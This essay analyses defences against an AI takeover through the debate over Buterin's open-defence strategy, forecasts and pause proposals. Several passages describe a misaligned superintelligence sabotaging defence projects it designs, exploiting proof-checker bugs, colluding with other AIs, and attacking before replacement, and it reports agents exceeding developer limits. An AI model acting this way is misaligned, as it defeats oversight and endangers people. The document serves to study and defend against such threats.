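Kokotajlo also objects that surviving a surprise attack doesn't guarantee winning the war that might follow. France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still face an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. He agrees that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, total defeat, and he suspects that a real takeover would be messier than the one in his scenario. But he thinks humanity's position would be grim by that stage.

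Filters and secure computers can't defeat an army, which seriously limits what the strategy can achieve. They can prevent a quick, easy takeover and force the AI into a slower one that people are more likely to notice. Whether the extra difficulty deters the AI depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. The AI can wait if its position is secure, but it may attack even at poor odds if it expects its developers to replace it next month.

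Kokotajlo also questions the preference for armour. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone enough body armour isn't feasible. He would prefer armour where both are possible, but thinks each threat needs its own answer, and that the answer to superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are always trustworthy. Armour is much more practical against airborne viruses than against bullets, though, because a good filter cleans the air in a whole room without anyone having to wear anything.

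The two sides have since moved closer together on the number of leading AIs. In *AI 2040*, a positive scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, governments delay superintelligence, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to EconoTimes, Buterin argues that public model weights reduce the lead of closed laboratories and give more people defensive tools. The best downloadable model lags by about three months, which is within Kokotajlo's limit, but the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and the gap might widen when progress speeds up.

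### Demski: the attacker would be building the defences

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, raised two objections to Buterin's essay. The first is that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can describe in advance, so showing that viruses, hacking and persuasion might fail doesn't show that humans are safe. In the newsletter *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concluded from the cryptography announcements in December that AI will gain abilities that nobody considered beforehand, some of them obvious only in hindsight.

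Buterin's defences partly answer Demski's objection because many of them don't depend on predicting the exact attack. A filter removes particles whatever germ they carry, and a memory-safe language prevents flaws that nobody has thought of. But each defence protects against one broad kind of attack, so filters and secure software won't help if the AI finds a method that uses neither germs nor computers. No list of defences can remove this uncertainty. Demski's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the defences would be enough, but not to doubt that they would make a takeover harder.

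Demski's second objection is that the best AIs in the scenario, which are allied, would also be designing the air sensors, vaccines and verified software. If one of those tools threatened their plans, they could avoid inventing it or deliver a poor version. A report on a new sensor might leave out the most promising design, for example, or a detection program might work on every known virus except one.

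Davidson thought the AIs would struggle to hide this. He suggested a test:

1. The company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects.
2. Human experts write their own list without seeing the AI's.
3. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI missed, the company treats this as evidence of deliberately poor work.
4. It then trains the AI against such behaviour, and hopes that the AI becomes more honest in general.

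The test can catch an AI only when the AI leaves out ideas that people could have had. A superintelligence could offer all of those and withhold ideas that only it could have. It could also propose an excellent project and carry it out badly. An honest AI will sometimes miss good ideas, so one missing idea is weak evidence of sabotage. Training against failures might also teach the AI to hide its sabotage better. Davidson himself doubted that the company would put in this much effort.

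Kokotajlo replied by comparing a hostile AI to OpenAI. He thinks that if outside experts listed the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, the company might be doing none of them. This wouldn't prove bad intent, because people disagree about what OpenAI ought to do. A hostile AI could likewise make a show of funding impressive defensive projects while leaving out the few that would stop it. Some employees would become suspicious but would struggle to convince the rest.

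Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison understated the employees' power, because if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences, they would have much more influence over it than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be "a different situation". He had been imagining a few worried junior staff under managers who trusted the AI. Sabotage is therefore most dangerous when the people in charge already believe the AI is safe.

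Some defences are much harder to sabotage than others, because people can check them without trusting their designer:

- **Air filters.** A technician can release harmless particles in a room and measure how quickly they disappear. One commenter imagined filters that stop every virus except the attacker's. That would be difficult with an ordinary filter, which traps particles mechanically and can't tell which virus they contain.
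- **Verified software.** People can rely on the proof checker instead of the AI that wrote the proof. But Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, warned that a superintelligence might write proofs that exploit bugs in the checker or predictable mistakes in human understanding. Running several checkers by different teams would help with the bugs, but less with the human mistakes.
- **Pandemic detectors.** Officials can secretly add unfamiliar genetic material to some samples and see whether the system finds it. They can test only for what they think of adding.
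- **Chips.** Inspectors can miss a very small trojan, so a design from an untrustworthy AI is especially risky. Older or simpler chips that people designed without it are a safer choice.

This is also a reason to build defences now. People designed existing filters and proof checkers before any AI could carry out such subtle sabotage, and those designs will still be available later.

### Yudkowsky: people don't prepare

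Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, hadn't read Buterin's essay when he joined the discussion. He questioned the general hope that gradual progress would keep defensive AI ahead of harmful AI. Some chatbots had drawn users into delusions, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid hadn't led to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to huge spending on early defences.

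Plenty of recent evidence supports this. Congo's main local Ebola test missed the 2026 outbreak, and OpenSSL had almost no funding until the Heartbleed bug.

But people sometimes prepare early. Cryptographers had standards for quantum-resistant encryption ready before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break the old kind. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in existing cryptography, a replacement was already available. Project Glasswing also gave some defenders a powerful tool before most attackers had anything similar. In both cases, though, most organisations were slow to use the defence. This suggests Yudkowsky's criticism applies more to installing defences than to inventing them.

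Buterin's argument is vulnerable here because he assumes that the second-strongest AI would install everything it could. Somebody has to give it the money, the factories and permission to enter the buildings. Even if a city could fit filters in every school within a year, budget disputes may delay the work by a year.

### Finnveden: several hostile AIs might work together

Buterin relies on rival AIs to keep one another in check. Finnveden pointed out that if several superintelligences exist and all are misaligned, they may cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Giving the army, the police and the power grid to different AI companies wouldn't help much in that case.

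Demski was also concerned that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Suppose each of five companies has a 40% chance of producing a trustworthy superintelligence. If the chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one company succeeds. If all five use the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is still 40%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is not optimistic about the methods themselves. According to the summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

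Davidson asked why hostile AIs would cooperate with one another rather than with people. If even one of them sided with humanity, it could expose the others. Humans also have courts and contracts and are used to upholding them, while AIs planning a coup would have to trust promises made by law-breakers. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law. Another commenter, GideonF, noted that an AI might gain more from a deal with humans. With three AIs, each could expect about a third of the future's resources from a joint takeover, but one that helped humanity defeat the other two might ask for 80%.

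Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once humans stopped being useful. Finnveden was willing to try offering deals, but thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer enough, even if doing so would save them. He also expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after a takeover, so that they wouldn't have to rely on promises. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not. He still thought a few people could make an acceptable offer to an AI with modest wants.

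*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that in the summer of 2026 groups of AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set and sometimes coordinated with each other. This makes cooperation between AIs harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that rival superintelligences would choose to cooperate.

### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement comes down to four assumptions:

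| Assumption | Outcome if defenders are lucky | Outcome if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leading AIs | Several stay close together, so a rival can design and run defences | One is far ahead and can buy up or undermine its rivals |
| Trustworthiness | At least one AI is honest and can expose sabotage by the others | None is honest, so people can rely only on defences they can check themselves |
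| Speed of progress | Dangerous abilities arrive over many years, and new programmes can finish | They arrive within months, and only existing defences count |
| Deployment time | Filters and secure systems are in place before people lose control | Good designs exist, but few people have them |

The second assumption matters most if the attacker is superintelligent. Having several leading AIs helps little if all of them are hostile, and a slow takeover helps little if the same AIs run the factories that make the filters. Buterin's argument is quite strong if at least one AI near the frontier is honest. If none is, defences can still delay an attack or reduce deaths, but Kokotajlo and Demski make the stronger case about who would eventually win.

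The assumptions also affect each other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Theft would add another leading AI, but a copy of an untrustworthy model would probably be untrustworthy too.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

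Kokotajlo and Buterin agreed in 2025 that defences have a better chance if superintelligence arrives later. Many forecasts now put its arrival sooner than they did then. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, revised theirs on 10 November 2026 after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later.

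| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI able to take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
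| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

Mowshowitz's forecast comes from *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and Patel's from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The first two forecasts in the table assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecasts are also of different events. An AI that can do a research company's work isn't necessarily able to overthrow a government, although it could help build an AI that is.

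Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about whether better AIs can keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this to continue for long. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated soon, probably followed by rapid acceleration. Nobody has observed such an acceleration, so forecasters can use METR's figure to estimate how fast AIs are improving AI research now, but it is much less useful for predicting when that improvement will stop.

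These forecast dates can change by a year or more within a few months, so they are a poor basis for a plan that works only if they are right. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the *AI 2040* scenario, announced that July, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In August the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's estimate implied. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) revised the estimate of how fast *AI 2027*'s numerical measures had advanced from about 65% to about 75% of the predicted pace.

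In November, Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his own views and thought anyone more confident was crazy. It is sensible for a funder to be similarly uncertain.

### Can the defences arrive in time?

Davidson's remark about delays of several years gives only a rough idea of how long deployment takes, but three defences from earlier sections allow a more detailed estimate.

Quantum-resistant encryption, the cyber example, has unusually good prospects because the standards exist and software updates can install much of it. Even so, planned adoption dates range from 2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI to 2035 for some governments. Ordinary web encryption took just over four years to double its share of page loads, even with free, automatic certificates.

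An inspectable security chip takes longer. At 11 months per attempt, the pace of IHP's open production run, engineers who submitted a finished design in January 2027 and needed one correction would have working chips around the end of 2028. Manufacturers then have to put those chips into products. If owners replace a fifth of their devices each year, starting in 2029, they will replace the last old ones by the end of 2033. Commercial factories can work faster, but a company with a secure new chip still has to persuade people to buy it.

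For biology, suppose a country wants to clean the air in 5 million classrooms, offices and other shared rooms. If each installation crew can fit four rooms a day for 250 days a year, 5,000 crews could finish in a year. Training the crews and expanding the filter factories might take another year or two. The work could be complete around 2029 if the government treated it as an emergency and paid for it from the start of 2027. Otherwise, most rooms might still have no filter in 2040.

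| Defence | First useful protection | Widespread protection |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-resistant encryption | First half of 2027, at the quickest companies | 2030 to 2035 |
| Inspectable security chip | About 2029 | About 2034 |
| Air cleaning in shared rooms | 2027, where owners buy filters now | About 2029 in an emergency programme |

If the shortest forecasts are right, none of these will be widespread when superintelligence arrives. If Patel is right about 2030, an emergency air-cleaning programme could finish in time and the encryption work would be partly done. If full automation takes until 2040, all three could be finished, along with much of the verified software that Buterin wants.

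The attack might come well after superintelligence does. Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when an AI gains an ability, when it affects the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter. In *AI 2027*, more than two years pass between the first superhuman AI and the attack. An AI that killed everyone before it had enough robots to run power stations would lose its electricity. Those robots may be some way off, since Erdil expects that even in 2027 robots will be doing simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

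Defenders could use this interval to install filters, but only while they still control the factories and budgets. If the leading AI has already persuaded governments to rely on it, defenders may permanently lose that control long before anyone sees an attack, and people may not notice at the time.

AI could also shorten the work by helping to design the chip, write the proofs and plan the installers' routes. Buterin expects a world with superintelligence to deploy defences much faster than today's world, and he is probably right about the steps that consist of thinking. Physical steps such as making chips, shipping parts and entering buildings would speed up only once robots and factories improved too.

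A funder can combine forecasts instead of choosing one. Suppose a programme will finish in 2030, and the funder thinks it has a 20% chance of being in time if Kokotajlo is right and a 75% chance if Erdil is. If the funder considers both views equally likely, the overall chance is about 48%. That could easily justify an air-cleaning programme, which would also prevent ordinary infections in the meantime.

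Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. For open defence, this means dividing the money between measures that take very different amounts of time to deploy. A hospital can install software updates and buy portable filters within weeks, and a laboratory can start testing detectors with unfamiliar samples this winter. A new chip will take years to reach most users, so it will help mainly if the longer forecasts are right.

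## Weighing defence against restricting AI

All these defences would be more likely to work if dangerous AI arrived later. A donor or government could therefore spend money on slowing AI, through laws or a pause, instead of on filters and secure software. It could also help a careful AI company stay ahead of careless ones. Buterin has argued with supporters of both alternatives, although he accepts part of the case for slowing down.

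### The break with the Future of Life Institute

In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a large gift of the cryptocurrency SHIB. Two years later the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. When Buterin distanced himself from the institute in March 2026, he said that refusals built into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines are fragile, and warned that large political campaigns can easily have authoritarian results.

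The criticism is right about refusals in models that people can download, because users can remove them. It is weaker for companies that screen DNA orders on their own computers, where customers can't tamper with the software. Imperfect safeguards also stop some people, which leaves fewer attacks for filters and vaccines to deal with.

Political campaigns are harder to judge. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that too little regulation of AI would be far worse than too much, and that involving the public isn't very dangerous. She also thinks a world that stopped developing AI would probably start again before long. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again.

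This is a good answer to people who worry that a pause would last too long, but Buterin worries more about who would control AI during the pause. A law that stopped companies but exempted the armed forces would leave the most powerful models with the organisations he trusts least. Campaigners could answer this objection by demanding rules that also bind governments, though governments would be less likely to pass them.

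Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, replied to Buterin, but both men support secure chips and formal verification. Secure chips can protect a phone's owner from thieves and let inspectors check that a data centre is obeying a limit on AI training. Someone who can't decide between Buterin and the institute could therefore start with these two technologies.

### A way to switch off the world's AI hardware

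In January 2025 Buterin conceded that defences alone might come too late, but he doubted that ordinary AI laws would solve the problem, because they tend to fit the technology of the moment. His example was SB-1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Buterin, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million a few months later.

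He proposed controlling the hardware instead, if making people liable for harm proved too weak. The goal was to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. One version would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies publish digital signatures. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
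3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies can authorise all of the hardware or none of it.

In an emergency, one body could stop all the machines covered by the scheme by refusing to sign. The all-or-nothing rule would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army. Inspectors could check machines at random. Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. He argues that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

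The scheme would take years to cover enough hardware, because existing machines don't have the chip. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, old machines stay in use, and every new machine has the chip from the start of 2028. Machines with the chip would provide 75% of computing power at the start of 2030, 90% in spring 2031 and 99% in 2034. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, the bodies could cut computing power by only about three-quarters. A country that made its own chips without the lock would lower that share further.

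Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start, including by mistake. If each body misses its deadline in one week out of 1,000, because of a strike or a computer fault, there is about a 14% chance each year that the hardware will stop by accident. A grace period of a few weeks would make accidents rarer, but would also give a dangerous AI a few more weeks to run. Any of the bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature unless it got something in return.

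An attacker who wanted to keep the machines running would have to steal or forge all three signatures, which is harder than stealing one. But the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show why the signatures would need to resist quantum computers and why the chips would need a safe way to change signature methods. Attackers would also target that update process.

A cut would also lose its effect over time. If researchers needed only a third as much computing power each year to get the same results, they would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. They would probably take longer, because they would have fewer computers for experiments, but Buterin is right to call the pause a stopgap.

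The proposal also conflicts with his later slogan about owning your own silicon, since owners of industrial hardware could not run it without outside permission. Exempting consumer devices limits the loss of freedom, but data centres that run vulnerability scanners or design vaccines would stop along with all the others.

### When the companies asked for a slower pace

For a few days in September 2026, the leading AI companies seemed to agree with their critics. In a span of nine hours, the heads of the four biggest endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning about the threat to humanity.

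ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety. Putting it into practice is harder* (2026) describes the plan put forward by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Independent evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops inside the companies so that they could monitor safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow. Amodei also listed three possible international agreements, from easiest to hardest:

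- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests for cyber and biological risks before companies release their models
- a "speed limit" on AI that can develop better versions of itself

A speed limit would be less demanding for governments than Buterin's shutdown, because research would continue at a slower rate. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But a modest slowdown is harder to verify, because inspectors can more easily tell whether a data centre is running than whether its AI is improving slightly too quickly.

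The companies were also asking for help they might not get. The obstacles ABC News lists are competition between companies and with China, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. By 3 December Amodei had published a second essay, with five requirements for legislation, and Mowshowitz was reviewing OpenAI's latest frontier model. So the September statements hadn't stopped new models from appearing, although development might have been faster without them.

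### Should a careful company stop or stay ahead?

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, published in October 2026, considers what careful people should do if the world doesn't agree to slow down. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop even if their rivals continue, that their employees should resign, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

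*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument before criticising it. Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause ("Plan A"), and he supports working for one but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore argues that a large share of the futures that turn out well depend on "Plan C", in which AI development continues. If the most careful companies have already stopped, only careless ones will be developing AI under Plan C.

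Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize. Safety measures such as closer monitoring during training take money and time. A company with a lead can spare both, but may skip the measures if a rival is about to overtake it. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so staying in the race seems less reckless to Decker than to Christiano.

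Mowshowitz accepts that many good outcomes may have to come without a pause, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he doubts that asking people to stop damages Plan C as much as Alexander thinks, and expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even if no pause follows. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes one such version. A company stops its research on more capable AI and moves the staff to safety and product work, then restarts the research if its rivals don't also pause.

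A conditional pause harms the company less than a permanent one, but the company must later decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals have really paused. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that wanted to resume anyway might also easily conclude that a rival was cheating.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide pause if the careful company keeps going, and a 90% chance of a good outcome if the pause happens. The last column of the table shows how likely a pause would have to become for stopping to be the better choice.

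| Case | Good outcome with no pause, if the company keeps going | Good outcome with no pause, if it stops | Chance of a pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead matters a lot | 60% | 40% | 46% |
| Its lead matters little | 45% | 40% | 19% |
| Its lead matters a lot, but it resumes if nobody follows | 60% | 55% | 23% |

In the first case, stopping would have to make a pause more than four times as likely, which is a lot to expect from one company. In the other two, it would have to make a pause roughly twice as likely. The resignation in September suggests that a dramatic gesture can influence the debate, but nobody knows how much it contributed to the executives' statements. Alexander's conclusion depends heavily on how much safer the careful company's AI would be than its rivals'.

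### Buterin's reply to Alexander

Buterin doubts that the careful company's AI would be safe enough. In his November reply, he argues that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for America to win the AI race, because in both, people who believe they are the good side build the dangerous technology first. He thinks the Bay Area's AI community has shifted from trying to persuade a large coalition to trusting a small one.

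EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists three assumptions that Buterin questions: that people can align a very powerful system, that they can separate its abilities from its safety, and that the leading company can stay in control under pressure. He also points out that AI companies' plans for sharing the wealth focus on their own countries. People elsewhere would have no enforceable claim to it.

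He suggests spreading defensive tools widely and also creating a "transparent sandbox", in which several countries would each hold part of a model's weights. No single organisation would have the complete model, much as no single SecureDNA server has the complete key. This could prevent a secret takeover of the model, but one country could also stop everyone from using it by withdrawing its part.

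Alexander replied that Buterin had misjudged his priorities. According to a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he would first seek a pause that included governments, and then a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might not agree, but he doesn't think people who tried and failed to get an agreement should then press the better side to surrender. He compares such pressure to asking Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil.

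Pace offers other analogies, in which the second group builds the same dangerous thing as the first. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough to threaten everybody, and another starts building its own to seize power first. A government that discovered both projects would have little reason to reward the second.

Pace's analogy fits if the careful company is almost as likely as its rivals to lose control of its AI, and Alexander's fits if it is much less likely to. They therefore disagree mainly about the most important number in the table above, and neither analogy is evidence of what that number is.

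The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 give Alexander some support, because companies with closed models made them and could warn the US government while keeping the methods secret. Mowshowitz expects AI to produce more surprises, and thinks some could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead. But the December warning was useful because a published replacement was already available, which gives Buterin some support too.

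Alexander and Buterin could both accept a company that kept its lead but gave outside defenders early access to its models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. They would still disagree about what the company should do next. Alexander would let it build a superintelligence if every attempt at a pause failed, while Buterin doesn't want safety to depend on the company's promises.

Buterin says an employee who thinks the work is too dangerous could resign and publicly explain why. The employee could also leave quietly or move to work that is entirely beneficial. These options affect the AI race differently. A well-known scientist's resignation may influence politicians, but if a company's safety staff all leave, nobody may be left to notice a problem.

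### Do defensive projects give companies an excuse?

AI companies also pay for defence. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, and the OpenAI Foundation is helping SecureBio detect pandemics sooner. Critics can reasonably worry that companies will point to such projects whenever someone asks them to slow down.

*How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* compares AI development with virology. Someone could found a company to do dangerous virus experiments more responsibly than its competitors, hoping to learn enough to stop any future pathogen. Few people worried about pandemics do this, yet many worried about AI work at the companies building it.

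The comparison is a serious challenge to the plan of building superintelligence first. It is a much weaker objection to air filters, because making them doesn't require more powerful AI. A funder can ask whether a defensive project would still be worth doing if AI development stopped tomorrow. Filters and sewage monitors clearly would be. Glasswing is a mixed case. Old software would still have flaws, but the advances that help Anthropic find them also improve attackers' tools.

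Companies can give critics less reason to suspect an excuse by accepting limits that go against their own interests. Giving outside evaluators access is a start, if they can publish what they find. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety efforts continued. Neither step shows that a company would halt a profitable model, so the suspicion remains reasonable.

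### Do they take money and talent from regulation?

Money a donor spends on air filters can't also fund a campaign for an AI pause. Buterin's gifts supported both kinds of work, since he also gave to Crypto Relief, which later funded research on airborne disease. But the two often need different people. A ventilation engineer, for example, won't necessarily be good at drafting laws. They are more likely to compete for experts in cryptography and chip security, who could build secure devices or design ways to verify compliance with a treaty.

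Campaigns can also bring in money for technology. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo credits climate activists with helping to get funding into renewable energy. He thinks money would do less to speed up research on making AI trustworthy, because progress is harder to measure and funding is less of a bottleneck. Air filters are more like solar panels than AI research in both respects, since anyone can count the rooms with a working filter and more money buys more filters.

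The more serious danger may be that funding defence draws political attention away from restricting AI. A minister who doesn't want to confront a powerful industry could fund filters, which almost nobody opposes, and announce that the government has dealt with AI risk. Organisations that accept such funding could reduce this danger by saying publicly which threats their tools don't address.

### Dividing the effort

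Restrictions on AI can hurt defenders by taking away tools they need. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A hospital responding to a cyberattack in those weeks might have badly needed those models. The harm to open-source software was probably small, because maintainers already had far more bug reports than they could handle. Future restrictions could exempt vetted defenders, but Buterin's hardware shutdown couldn't, because its signatures would cover every machine or none.

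A pause in AI development can help defenders if they use the extra time. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that slowing down doesn't automatically produce more care, and that its supporters rarely explain how it would. One possible explanation is that defenders would use the time to install defences. Suppose a programme to fit filters in buildings needs four years and dangerous AI is three years away. The programme would finish a year late without a pause, and a year early with a two-year pause. If nobody ran the programme, the buildings would still have no filters when the pause ended.

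When the result depends on both a defence and a restriction on AI, extra effort does the most good on whichever is less likely to happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the government will pay for the filters and an independent 10% chance of a pause, so the chance of getting both is 8%. Making the pause ten percentage points more likely would raise that to 16%, but doing the same for the filters would raise it only to 9%. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of getting both would be 1%. Adding ten points to either would raise it to 2%, and adding ten points to both would raise it to 4%, so donors with different interests would have a reason to coordinate.

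These calculations change if dangerous AI is ten years away, because the filters would then be ready without a pause. They also change if Kokotajlo and Demski are right that a hostile superintelligence would eventually get past every defence. In that case, a pause would be valuable mainly because it gave researchers time to make AI trustworthy, and installing more filters during the pause would have little effect on who won.
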